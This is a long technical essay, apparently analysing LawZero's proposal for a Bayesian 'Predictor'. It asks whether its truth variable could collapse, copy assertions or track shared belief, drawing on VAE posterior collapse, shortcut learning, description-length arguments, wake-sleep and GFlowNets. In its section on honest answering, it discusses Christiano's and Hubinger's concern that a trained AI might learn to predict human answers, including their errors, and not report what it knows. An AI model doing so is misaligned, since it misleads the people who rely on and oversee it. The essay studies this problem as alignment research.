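A decoder can instead read the magazine before it predicts the website. The two agree on 68% of claims (0.8² + 0.2²), so when the magazine asserts a claim, the decoder can learn to assign a probability of 0.68 to the website asserting it too. The probability it gives to both assertions is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, the same as before. This decoder never uses T, so its exact posterior for T is the prior. An encoder that always returns 0.5 matches that posterior and incurs no penalty.

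| Model | Answer for T | log p(A) | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses T, exact inference | 0.94 | −1.079 | 0 | −1.079 |
| Uses T, imperfect inference | 0.80 | −1.079 | 0.115 | −1.194 |
| Ignores T, predicts the website from the magazine | 0.50 | −1.079 | 0 | −1.079 |
| Ignores T, predicts each source separately | 0.50 | −1.386 | 0 | −1.386 |

Longer texts work the same way. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it, so a flexible enough decoder can predict the text without any latent variable. A model that uses T can at best match that decoder, and any error in inferring T makes it do worse. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) reached this conclusion by treating the model as a code for sending messages. Sending T first and then the text is worthwhile only if the two-part message is efficient. With a powerful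 decoder and inexact inference it usually isn't, so ignoring T is the best solution even if training works perfectly.

### Tracing the cause

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues gave the first detailed account of collapse in text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). They wanted a latent variable to capture properties of a whole sentence, such as its topic or style, while the decoder predicted each word from the words before it. In nearly every run of the basic version, the encoder returned the prior for every sentence.

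They then modified the training to encourage use of the latent variable. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, an ordinary language model needed 100 nats per test sentence and their VAE needed 101, including 2 for the latent variable. When they hid all the preceding words from the decoder, the ordinary model needed 135 nats and the VAE needed 125, including 15 for the latent variable. The latent variable improved prediction only when the decoder couldn't see the preceding words, which were an easier source of the same information.

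He and colleagues studied the order in which the two networks learn. At the start of training, the encoder's outputs hardly depend on the text, so in our example it would return 0.5 for every claim. If we hold those outputs fixed, the best decoder makes an assertion equally likely whether T is 1 or 0, and the exact posterior becomes 0.5 too. This happens even if the decoder has no access to one source while predicting the other.

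A partly trained encoder has a milder effect. Suppose it returns 0.8 if both sources assert the claim, 0.5 if one does and 0.2 if neither does. The best decoder without access to the other source then treats each source as right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and its exact posterior after two assertions falls from 0.94 to 0.85. The penalty shrinks because the model's posterior has moved towards the encoder's mistaken estimates.

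In an experiment on artificial text, He and colleagues found that the exact posteriors moved away from the prior early in training and then returned to it, because the encoder had not kept up with them. They therefore updated the encoder until it stopped improving before each update of the decoder. On a set of texts from Yahoo, an ordinary language model needed 328.0 nats per text, a standard VAE needed 329.0 with nothing in the latent variable, and their version needed 328.2 with 5.6 nats in it. As in the two-source example, using the latent variable made almost no difference to prediction. Their version took 2.2 times as long to train as a standard VAE on this data set and 3.7 times as long on another.

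Collapse can also occur without a slow encoder. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied decoders so simple that they could calculate the exact posterior. Collapse still occurred, because log p(A) itself can have local optima at which some latent variables do nothing. The result depended on how much noise the model assumed in the data. They then trained larger networks with 200 latent variables on pictures of handwritten digits. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of the latent variables collapsed, compared with 27% at a variance of 1 and none at 0.01. But the models with the least noise fitted the data much worse, even after they readjusted the noise.

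*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for this effect. The latent variables collapse when the assumed noise variance exceeds the data's largest variance in any direction.

For claims, the error rate that the model assumes for its sources plays the role of noise. If the model assumes that sources are right 51% of the time, one assertion moves a prior of 0.5 only to 0.51, and the latent variable goes almost unused. If it assumes 99%, one assertion moves the same prior to 0.99, and the variable nearly copies the text. A builder who lowers the assumed error rate to prevent disuse may therefore cause copying instead.

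### Collapse and identifiability

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) proves that the exact posterior equals the prior if and only if the data are equally probable under every value of the latent variable. The earlier example of disuse showed one direction, because text that is equally probable either way can't change the odds. The converse also follows from Bayes' rule.

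Their main example has data from two distinct clusters and a latent variable that should indicate which cluster each point came from. A flexible model can fit one cluster with each value of the variable. It can also fit the whole data set with either value, which makes the variable useless. Both solutions have the highest possible likelihood, so the data don't favour the useful one.

This affects the earlier result that three independent sources are enough to identify their error rates, because that result assumes sources are related only through T. A decoder that predicts one article from another drops this assumption, so any number of sources can agree without T playing a part. Two models now fit the example equally well, one with a posterior of 0.94 and one with 0.50. If the prior gives them equal weight, the exact Bayesian answer is the average, 0.72.

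*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from factor analysis, a statistical method whose posterior can be computed exactly. It proposes the name "latent variable collapse" because the problem comes from the variable's weak connection to the data, not from how the posterior is calculated.

Collapse can also go unnoticed in systems that people use. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-examined Action Chunking Transformers, a popular method for training robots from human demonstrations. The method includes a latent variable meant to capture differences between demonstrations. On a cube-handover task with the default settings, no part of that variable was active at any checkpoint from step 50 to step 100,000. Even with the smallest positive KL weight tested, the variable carried at most about 0.0021 nats.

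### What the remedies would do to a truth variable

Bowman and colleagues weakened the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with a blank token. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) goes further by using a decoder that produces all the words in parallel and latent variables that carry the information about their order. To apply this approach to claims, a builder could have the decoder predict one article without seeing others on the same subject. What the articles agree on would then have to reach the decoder through a latent variable.

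In the two-source example, this would make T worth an average of 0.066 nats per claim if inference were exact. That is small next to the 328 nats it takes to encode a Yahoo text. The model would also get this gain by using T to encode whichever variable best explains the agreement. If writers follow a shared belief, that variable is the belief, so with a weaker decoder T could end up tracking the belief instead of going unused.

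Other remedies reduce the KL penalty for moving away from the prior. Bowman and colleagues started the penalty's weight at zero and gradually raised it to 1, but Lucas and colleagues found that collapse typically returned once the weight reached 1. With *free bits*, training ignores the penalty on each latent variable until that penalty passes a threshold. A related method, the delta-VAE, restricts the encoder so that its output distribution can never equal the prior.

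These methods suit a variable that should always carry information, such as a sentence's topic. A truth variable should often carry none, because when no record bears on a claim, the right answer is the prior. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 nats for every claim and the prior is 0.5. Free bits would not penalize the encoder for returning any probability from 0.28 to 0.72, even without evidence. A delta-VAE with the same minimum would force it to return at most 0.28 or at least 0.72.

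A builder could instead apply the minimum to the average over many claims, but an encoder can move away from the prior without carrying information. An encoder that returned 0.8 for every claim would be 0.19 nats from the prior each time, yet its output would not help separate true claims from false ones. When He and colleagues raised the KL weight gradually, they similarly saw the divergence from the prior grow early in training while the latent variable held little information about the text. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) uses no minimum and makes the prior depend on the context. For claims, such a prior could differ between medicine and astrology, but it could also come to reflect what people in each field believe.

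More encoder updates would be the safest change, because they only bring the network closer to the exact posterior. They would make the second row of the table match the first by removing the penalty of 0.115 nats, but the model would still only tie with the one that ignores T.

Wang and colleagues break such ties by restricting the decoder so that different latent values always give the data different probabilities. On the Yahoo texts, this raised the share of active latent variables from zero to 80% with almost no change in fit, although training took much more computation. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, pursue the same goal by adding a term to the training loss, without restricting the network's structure. For a yes-or-no claim, the decoder restriction requires only that a source assert true and false claims at different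 rates, and rates of 0.501 and 0.499 would be enough. A variable that copies the source, or one with true and false swapped, would also satisfy it.

All of these methods encourage the model to use a variable without specifying what it should stand for. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) does both for the steps of a language model's reasoning. It treats the truth of each step as a yes-or-no latent variable and searches for the combination of true and false steps that best fits the known correct answer to the problem. It then trains a network on these combinations to judge new reasoning without the answer. The known answers help tie the variable to truth, but most disputed claims have no such answer.

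### Does Requirement 4.6 prevent collapse?

Under Requirement 4.6, LawZero's main safeguard, the Explainer must list "X is true" whenever a record asserts X. Bengio and colleagues argue that this helps keep "X is true" from coming to mean only that someone said X, because the model has to represent the claim's truth separately. They also want the requirement to provide gradients, the signals used to adjust the network during training, for facts that nobody observed.

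The rule guarantees that the model contains the variable, but the variable can still go unused. The latent variables that collapsed in the experiments above were also part of their VAEs.

A gradient doesn't guarantee that the model uses a latent variable either. Suppose the encoder returns 0.5 for every claim and the decoder predicts the website from the magazine. If we make the decoder depend slightly on T, predicting 0.69 when T is 1 and 0.67 when T is 0, the average score falls very slightly, so training doesn't favor using T. Bengio and colleagues write that because the latent statements generate gradients, the stated reasoning must contribute to accurate prediction, but in this example it contributes nothing.

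Their proposal protects more strongly against T going unused, because it requires the training loss to reach zero only at the exact posterior for every query, including queries about T. The VAE objective lacks this property, since it gives the same score to a model that answers 0.94 and one that answers 0.50. An objective with this property would penalize a model for leaving T unused wherever the exact posterior differs from the prior. The size of that difference depends on how much weight the prior gives to models that use T. Bengio and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour such models, because one fact can account for many assertions.

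Disuse is at least easy to test for, even without knowing whether celery causes migraine. A tester can compare the Predictor's probability that the website asserts the claim if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. If the two are equal, T is not affecting the prediction.

A variable that passes Requirement 4.6 could still mean the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues rely on the wider pattern of evidence, not on this requirement alone, to settle what it means. If the variable had a hidden meaning other than truth, they expect the model would need a longer description, and the hidden meaning would have to "earn back" the extra length by explaining the data better.

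A latent variable for shared belief could improve prediction enough to offset that penalty, because where belief and truth differ, belief better predicts what people write. In the Great Wall example, measurements of eyesight are evidence against the belief, but they are far fewer than the pages that repeat it.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that drift in some meanings is dangerous only if the errors line up to allow a particular harm, which they expect to be rare. Where the evidence leaves a meaning unclear, they want the Predictor to express uncertainty, so that a safety check on its outputs becomes more cautious. But errors can line up because they share a cause. If toxicologists wrongly agreed that a solvent was harmless, a Predictor that tracked their belief would confidently underestimate the danger in every query about it.

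## Shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the cost of representing truth

A network that uses its truth variable can still fill it with something easier to compute than truth. Machine-learning researchers call such a substitute a *shortcut*, meaning a rule that works on the training data but fails wherever it departs from the rule the designers intended. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers that rely on texture instead of shape. Such a classifier might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because both have wrinkled skin. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) finds shortcuts throughout deep learning and recommends never crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can adequately explain its results.

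The obvious shortcut for the truth variable T is to copy the assertion A. The intended rule is to weigh all the evidence, including who made the assertion and whom they copied.

A preference for simplicity can enter a system like the Predictor through training or through the prior. Training may find simple networks more easily than complex ones, which affects how far the network Q is from the exact posterior P<sub>n</sub>. The prior gives more weight to short descriptions of the world, which affects P<sub>n</sub> itself. Most experiments on shortcuts concern training, while LawZero's argument that the variable will track truth concerns the prior.

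### Simple rules that beat better ones

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training methods to find simple functions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strong it can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each of their artificial examples consisted of 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. A single threshold on one number separated the classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 also separated them perfectly, but only with several thresholds, because the classes alternated along its range.

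Shah and colleagues tested which numbers a trained network used by shuffling some of them among the examples. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple number, but its performance stayed perfect when they shuffled the 49 others, so it had used none of them. Networks likewise used only the digit in pictures that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck.

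Shah and colleagues then made the simple number uninformative for 10% of the examples, so no rule based on it could be right more than 95% of the time. The networks still relied on it alone, although the complex numbers would have allowed 100% accuracy. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

Hermann and colleagues distinguished two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how often it indicates the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Their examples contained a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, for instance 85%. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its signal, in some experiments to 64 times the strength of the core feature. Amplifying the signal adds no information, so an ideal classifier would ignore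 it, but the trained networks relied on the shortcut more than such a classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear models, though one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

Researchers have no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) varies how many bits a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must combine to compute a feature. By that standard, A is about as available as a feature can be, because the record states it directly. To estimate T, a network has to combine many records. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it correlates with the true label. If people are usually right about things that somebody has measured, copying what they say about those things should be especially easy to learn.

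The shuffling test could be adapted to the Predictor by swapping what the sources say about different claims while leaving the measurements in place, then doing the reverse. A sound Predictor should respond to both swaps, since assertions and measurements are both evidence, whereas a copying network would respond only to the first swap.

### How often copying has to fail

All these experiments used labelled examples, which the Predictor would have only for claims with a factual record, such as a measurement. For those claims, we can estimate how often copying must fail before training removes it.

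Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length has two parts. One is L, the number of bits needed to describe the model. The other is N × D, where N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. A complex rule therefore beats a simple one when

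N > (L<sub>complex</sub> − L<sub>simple</sub>) / (D<sub>simple</sub> − D<sub>complex</sub>).

They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. The network was trained to classify each digit as smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour provided an easier but less reliable clue. For each set-up, they calculated how many examples a network should need before it switched from one clue to another, then trained networks on data sets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

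Now suppose that each measurement in the Predictor's data comes with a published claim about the same quantity. A network that weighs the evidence takes 10,000 more bits to learn than one that copies the claim, but it always gives the right answer. The copying network does learn how often published claims are wrong, and lowers its confidence to match.

| Share of claims that the measurements contradict | Bits saved per record by weighing evidence | Records needed |
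|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 877,000 |
| None | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row would apply if a builder chose the "verified facts" because nearly everyone agrees on them. Training on such facts, however many, would never penalize a network for repeating common opinion.

The errors also have to be hard to recognize by other means. A network could copy everyone except tabloids if the measurements mostly contradict tabloids, or copy the experts if they contradict only popular misconceptions. Both rules are shortcuts, and each needs its own counterexamples. Tools for finding shortcuts can miss them. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports that, on a set of bird photographs, its measure of availability failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

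More data doesn't always help either. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues added watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape, but only in the settings the networks had trained on. The watermarks took longer to learn because there were many patterns. The networks relied on the digit when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. Shared belief could play the same role in text, because it predicts what people write better than truth does. More text would then reveal the errors of simple copying, but it wouldn't correct a variable that tracks belief rather than truth.

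Most claims have no factual record at all, so nothing in the data directly penalizes copying. For those claims, LawZero relies on the prior.

### LawZero's argument from description length

Bengio and colleagues call their Assumption 4.10 "factual latent dominance". They expect that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior probability will typically include facts about the world, and that these facts will explain much of the data.

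The argument starts from the premise that people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world, and their statements come from their beliefs. A model that includes the facts should therefore give the observed text a higher probability than one that treats each statement as having no further explanation.

We can quantify their point that one fact can explain what many authors wrote. Suppose that half of all claims are true and that 20 sources assert or deny each one, with each source right 80% of the time. If we encode every answer separately, each claim takes 20 bits. If we first encode whether the claim is true, which takes 1 bit, we then need only 0.72 bits per source to record whether it was right, for a total of 15.4 bits. Over 10,000 claims, this saves 46,000 bits.

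A model could make the same saving without a truth variable by predicting each source from the others, as in the earlier example of a magazine and a website. But with 20 sources, it might have to describe how each of the 190 pairs is related. With a truth variable, it needs only two error rates per source, or 40 in all. This is a good argument against treating assertions as separate events, and it would be even stronger with thousands of sources.

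Bengio and colleagues also argue that facts constrain one another. If a compound dissolves in water, many other statements about it become more or less likely. Records of assertions constrain one another much less, because two people can contradict each other and both records will still be accurate.

Remark 4.7 of the proposal contains the argument that a hidden meaning would have to explain the data better to make up for its extra length. For example, "X is true" might mean that X is true, except in texts about solvents, where it means that the industry says X. A prior based on description length halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits of hidden instructions would reduce it by a factor of 1,024, as Bengio and colleagues calculate in their 2025 paper. They expect most wrong meanings to fit some records but conflict with paraphrases, measurements and statements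 from other sources.

This makes arbitrary hidden meanings unlikely. It favours truth over belief only if truth is the shorter meaning, or explains enough additional data to make up for its extra length.

### Shared belief as the cheaper explanation

The calculation with 20 sources does not depend on the variable standing for truth. If the sources report their community's belief B with the same 80% accuracy, B saves the same 46,000 bits. The other parts of the argument apply to belief nearly as well. People's beliefs cause what they write more directly than the facts do, and one belief can appear in many languages. Beliefs also tend to be consistent with each other. For example, in 1980 the belief that acid caused ulcers agreed with the observation that acid-reducing drugs helped ulcers heal.

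A model of human text has to represent what people believe (B), whether or not it also represents what is true (T). It can't predict the Flat Earth Society's FAQ page from the shape of the Earth alone. Once the model includes B, adding T makes it longer. Requirement 4.6 ensures that a variable called "X is true" exists, but the shortest model that meets this requirement may use that name for B.

T can still be worth including if it explains observations that belief does not, such as the diaries' mentions of headaches after certain foods. We can keep the earlier probabilities for the diaries and for the community whose beliefs usually match the truth.

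If each food has only one such trace, T saves nothing, because a model can predict the trace equally well from B. A latent variable shortens the description only when it accounts for agreement among several observations. With two independent traces per food, T saves an average of 0.016 bits per claim, and with 20 it saves about 1.4 bits. If representing truth separately from belief takes an extra 10,000 bits, the data would have to cover about 620,000 claims with two traces each, or about 7,400 with 20 each, to offset this.

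By this reasoning, Assumption 4.10 is plausible for subjects such as chemistry, where every fact has many measurable effects. It is much less plausible for claims about events that left few traces, such as why a medieval king changed his mind, although a separate estimate of truth would be most useful for those claims.

Limited computing power could also favour belief. Bengio and colleagues (2025) explain that an approximate inference network tends to favour theories that take little computation to reason with. Quantum physics describes large molecules more accurately than chemistry does, but its calculations take so much computing power that a limited network would make better predictions with chemistry. They argue from this that training would select against theories containing hidden agents, because modelling an agent's plans takes extra computation.

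The same reasoning can count against truth. Working out from plant chemistry and human physiology whether celery causes migraine takes a lot of computation, while estimating what health writers think takes very little. A network with limited computing power might therefore underestimate how well the facts explain the data, and give too much weight to models that explain the data by what writers believe. More computing power should reduce this error. It would not reduce the number of bits needed to describe T, because that number is part of the exact posterior.

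### Whether it is simpler to predict people or to answer honestly

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed a similar problem in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose developers train an AI system to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. The system might learn to report what it has worked out about the world, which Christiano calls the intended policy, or it might learn to predict what a person would answer. The two policies give the same answers in training but differ on questions that people would get wrong.

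Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the second policy. The training answers may contain predictable human errors, and a system that reproduces those errors would score better than an honest one. The system may also need a model of people for its other tasks, and it could reuse that model to predict their answers. To answer honestly, it would have to learn something new, which is how to translate its internal concepts into ordinary language.

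In conversations over seven years, Christiano found that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected to find some way to get capable models to report honestly. According to a summary posted in reply, their intuition is that answering as well as it can seems a simpler way for a model to be right than predicting a person's answer. Christiano also describes many alignment researchers as very sceptical of the whole approach. He preferred to look for the simplest case in which it fails before concluding that the problem is hard.

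Evan Hubinger, who worked with Christiano on the problem, examined the argument about translation in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Answering honestly and predicting human answers both use the same world model, so the comparison depends on how many extra bits each needs once that model exists. Hubinger thinks that honest answering "very plausibly" needs no more than prediction does. A world model that includes people must already contain a lot of information about language, which an honest system could reuse.

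Hubinger also describes two cases where this fails. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract the meanings of words from it. If it represents how people reason in words, it will include their mistakes, and the simplest way to reuse it would copy those mistakes too. The second case is closer to the Predictor, which would learn from human text how words relate to the world.

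Christiano had proposed changing the prior so that the extra length honesty required would be offset elsewhere in the model. The system would have two outputs, one honest and one predicting people's answers, and the prior would require them to agree on suitable questions. A model that already contained the honest output would then need fewer bits to describe how people use language. Hubinger found several ways a model could get around this requirement. One version required agreement only on questions that the modelled person should be able to understand, so a model could satisfy it by representing people who understand nothing. Hubinger called this the problem of "humans with rocks for brains" and considered it nearly fatal to that version. Even if the method had worked, it would only have removed the advantage of predicting people's answers, and honesty would still have needed something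 else to favour it.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another possible remedy. In their example, the camera shows the same picture whether or not a diamond is still on its pedestal. Asked if the diamond is there, a system that predicts people's answers outputs yes in both cases, while an honest one outputs yes only when it is there. Training could therefore reward answers that vary more or are harder to predict, although random answers are also harder to predict.

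LawZero's design should make translation easier, because natural-language statements name the variables in its theories. But the neural network that assigns probabilities to these statements still has to connect their words to its own internal representations. "Most people believe X" is also a natural-language statement, so describing the world in words doesn't by itself make truth simpler to represent than belief.

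### Training on correct and incorrect answers

If compression favoured truth, a model trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect text should assign higher probability to the correct text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in the other they were coherent, meaning that a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem.

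Many experiments compare the correct answer with a single wrong one, which can be misleading. If half the answers in the training data are correct, a model that only matches their frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50% and divide the rest among the possible errors. With 12 equally likely errors, each would get about 4%, so the correct answer would be more probable than any one of them. Krestnikov instead divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of the correct answer and every error the generator could have produced. A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure.

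Models with 86 million weights scored 59.0% against random errors. They would have scored 77.6% if the correct answer had been compared only with the error that appeared in the data. Smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they spread probability over answers that never appeared. Models of every size, from 3.5 to 86 million weights, scored between 43.5% and 48.8% against a coherent false rule. The false answers were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. Among answers of equal length, the largest models scored 49.3%, giving the true and false rules almost equal probability.

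Krestnikov then trained larger models on 50/50 mixtures in which each error was one of many possible wrong answers, and varied how easily a model could predict which wrong answer would appear.

| How the training text chose its errors | Score at 474 million weights | Score at 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, in a way the models didn't learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
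| By one false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| From the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% | 43.7% |

When the models could learn which error to expect, the correct answer lost its advantage. In a direct comparison at 474 million weights, the correct answer still had 65% of the probability and the error from the training text had 35%, so the low score in the last row doesn't mean that the models favoured the false answer. That score came from the other possible errors, and may show only that the models were less sure of the right answer.

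These results support only part of the description-length argument. Random errors add to the description length because a model has to memorize each one, while a coherent false rule can be as short as a true one. But if length were decisive, models should favour truth more as the false rule gets longer. Krestnikov varied the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64, and the score for favouring truth didn't rise, with 55.6% for the shortest rule and 51.3% for the longest. Krestnikov therefore withdrew an earlier claim that models favour truth in proportion to the length of the false alternative. The 55.6% is also an unexplained exception, because the model still favoured the truth over a single consistent false rule.

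Repetition also affected the two kinds of error differently. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models gave the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. When the errors followed a coherent false rule, the models favored the more common answer. They gave the false answer a higher probability in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

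Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which every name had been replaced, so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text gave the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

Random errors resemble the independent slips of individual writers, and a coherent false rule resembles a mistaken belief that a whole community shares. The models filtered out some of the random errors but almost none of the errors that followed a coherent false rule. They were small and had neither source labels nor a separate variable for truth. Their data also contained little that could contradict a false rule, whereas LawZero expects false beliefs to conflict with measurements and other records. One of Krestnikov's variants came closer to LawZero's expectation by adding chained verification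 steps to the problems. The correct answer was then ranked above the coherent false rule's answer more often, but Krestnikov reported this only for comparisons with a single wrong answer, not for the more reliable score.

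## What the inference network is trained to match

Krestnikov's models learned only from text, so training could score them on what a solution said but never on whether it was right. The Predictor would have the same problem with most claims, because the records include A but not T. A world model that describes how facts lead to assertions can generate invented claims along with their truth values. These samples can be used to train a network to infer T from A, with every answer scored against the generated truth value.

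The attached values are correct only within the world model, so the network learns what the posterior would be if the world worked as the model describes.

### Learning from samples

The wake–sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 1995, uses both sources of examples. It trains a generative model p, which serves as the world model, alongside an inference network q. Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, describe its two phases, which look like this for a single claim:

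- In the *wake phase*, the algorithm takes a real record A, draws a value of T from q(T | A), and adjusts p to make that combination of T and A more probable.
- In the *sleep phase*, it draws T from p, draws A given T, and adjusts q to give the sampled T a higher probability.

The loss in the sleep phase is

−E<sub>p(T, A)</sub>[log q(T | A)],

the average of −log q over the samples. It is lowest when q equals p(T | A), the world model's own posterior.

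Suppose half of all claims are true and sources in the world model are right 80% of the time. A network that assigns probability 0.999 to A being correct has a loss of −ln 0.999 = 0.001 nats when the source is right and −ln 0.001 = 6.91 nats when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 6.91 = 1.38 nats per claim, compared with 0.50 for a network that assigns the correct probability of 0.8.

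| Probability that the network gives to T = A | Loss if sources in the world model are right 80% of the time | Loss if they are right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (copying) | 1.38 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 (ignoring the source) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the middle column, training on the samples discourages both copying claims and ignoring them, although nobody has checked any real claims. In the right-hand column, copying is correct. If real sources are right only 80% of the time, the samples can't reveal the world model's mistake, because that same model generates them.

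An inference network that copies assertions can cause this mistake. In the wake phase, it pairs nearly every assertion with a T of the same value, so the world model learns that sources are almost never wrong. Training the inference network on the world model's samples then reinforces the copying. With one source and half the claims true, the text is equally probable whatever the source's accuracy, so training does not move the two networks away from their starting point.

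Independent sources can break this loop. Suppose three sources are each right 80% of the time, but the network copies the first and the world model starts with an error rate of 0.1% for that source. The other two agree with each other more often than this world model predicts. If each phase runs until it stops improving, the first round raises the estimated error rate by about 16%, from 0.1% to roughly 0.12%. At that pace, it would take dozens of rounds to approach the correct 20%. If the sources all follow a shared belief, the same process would make T match that belief.

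*Flexible and accurate inference and learning for deep generative models* (2018) points out that the sleep phase also doesn't necessarily improve the lower bound on the data's probability, the quantity that variational training maximizes.

### When several explanations compete

The sleep-phase loss is the divergence KL(p ‖ q), averaged over samples, plus a constant. The penalty in a variational autoencoder is the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalizes errors differently. For the copying network in the example, KL(p ‖ q) is 0.88 nats and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.22 nats. If the network became still more certain, KL(p ‖ q) would grow without limit, while KL(q ‖ p) would never exceed 0.223 nats.

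The direction also matters when a network can't express the posterior exactly. Suppose a magazine says that celery causes migraine, and the two good explanations are that celery does cause it and that the author sells a celery-free diet. The posterior gives 0.49 to each explanation alone, 0.01 to both together and 0.01 to neither. A simple network assigns a separate probability to each explanation, so it can't express that probably exactly one of them is true.

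If this network minimizes KL(p ‖ q), it gives each statement a probability of 0.5, which is correct for each one separately. If it minimizes KL(q ‖ p), it gives one statement about 0.98 and the other about 0.02, and which one gets the higher probability depends on where training starts. *Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) calls the first behaviour mean-seeking and the second mode-seeking.

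Mean-seeking is safer for a truth variable, because the user sees 0.5 instead of a confident answer that is wrong half the time. It would be less suitable for a system that presents whole explanations, because half of the combinations drawn from this network would contain both statements or neither, although the posterior gives those combinations a total probability of only 0.02.

### Practising on real records

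Sleep-phase training never shows q a real record. Bornschein and Bengio's *reweighted* version adds an update that does. For each real record, it draws K values of T from q and gives each one the weight

w<sub>k</sub> = p(T<sub>k</sub>, A) / q(T<sub>k</sub> | A).

Reweighted wake–sleep divides the weights by their sum, then uses them to decide how strongly each draw adjusts p and q. A value that q proposes too rarely gets a large weight. The original wake phase is the special case with a single draw (K = 1). In one comparison, a model with 200 latent variables needed an estimated 116.3 nats per example after ordinary wake–sleep and 103.1 after the reweighted version. A more expressive inference network lowered this to 95.0.

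With few draws, this correction works poorly against copying. In the world model where sources are right 80% of the time, a draw that agrees with the source has a weight of 0.4/0.999 ≈ 0.4. A draw that disagrees has a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, but the copying network produces one only once in a thousand draws. With K = 5, all five draws agree with the source 99.5% of the time, and the update then reinforces copying. We could avoid this for one claim by trying both values of T, but not for thousands of related claims at once.

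Sleep samples don't have this problem, because T comes from the world model and disagrees with the source in one sample out of five. Bornschein and Bengio got their best results by training q with both kinds of update, but Le and colleagues found that combining them improved their models only slightly.

### Generative flow networks

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, learns to sample latent variables in proportion to a score called the reward. If the reward is the joint probability p(T, A), the network learns the posterior. It is called an *unnormalized* posterior because it equals the posterior multiplied by a constant, which may be infeasible to compute. The constant cancels when we compare two values of T.

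In the running example, a source asserts a claim. The joint probability is 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false, so a sound network's probabilities should have a ratio of 4 to 1. We can train it on the squared difference

(ln[q(T = 1)/q(T = 0)] − ln 4)².

This is zero for the answer 0.8. For the copying network, the ratio is 999 to 1 and the loss is 30.5.

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain et al., 2023) applies the idea to reasoning in words, where a latent text Z leads from a question X to an answer Y. A language model can easily calculate the probability of the complete text XZY. It can't easily sample a Z that fits both X and Y, because it writes from left to right and would have to choose Z before reaching Y. Hu and colleagues therefore started q as a copy of the language model and trained it with the reward R(Z) = p(XZY).

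Their loss compares stopping after i tokens (words or pieces of words) with continuing to token j and stopping there:

Σ<sub>i<j</sub> ( log [R(z<sub>1:i</sub>) q(z<sub>i+1:j</sub> | z<sub>1:i</sub>) q(stop | z<sub>1:j</sub>)] − log [R(z<sub>1:j</sub>) q(stop | z<sub>1:i</sub>)] )².

It reaches zero for every text only if q generates each one in proportion to its reward. The training texts can come from q, from a more random version of q, or from a store of earlier attempts, so training can include explanations that q would rarely generate.

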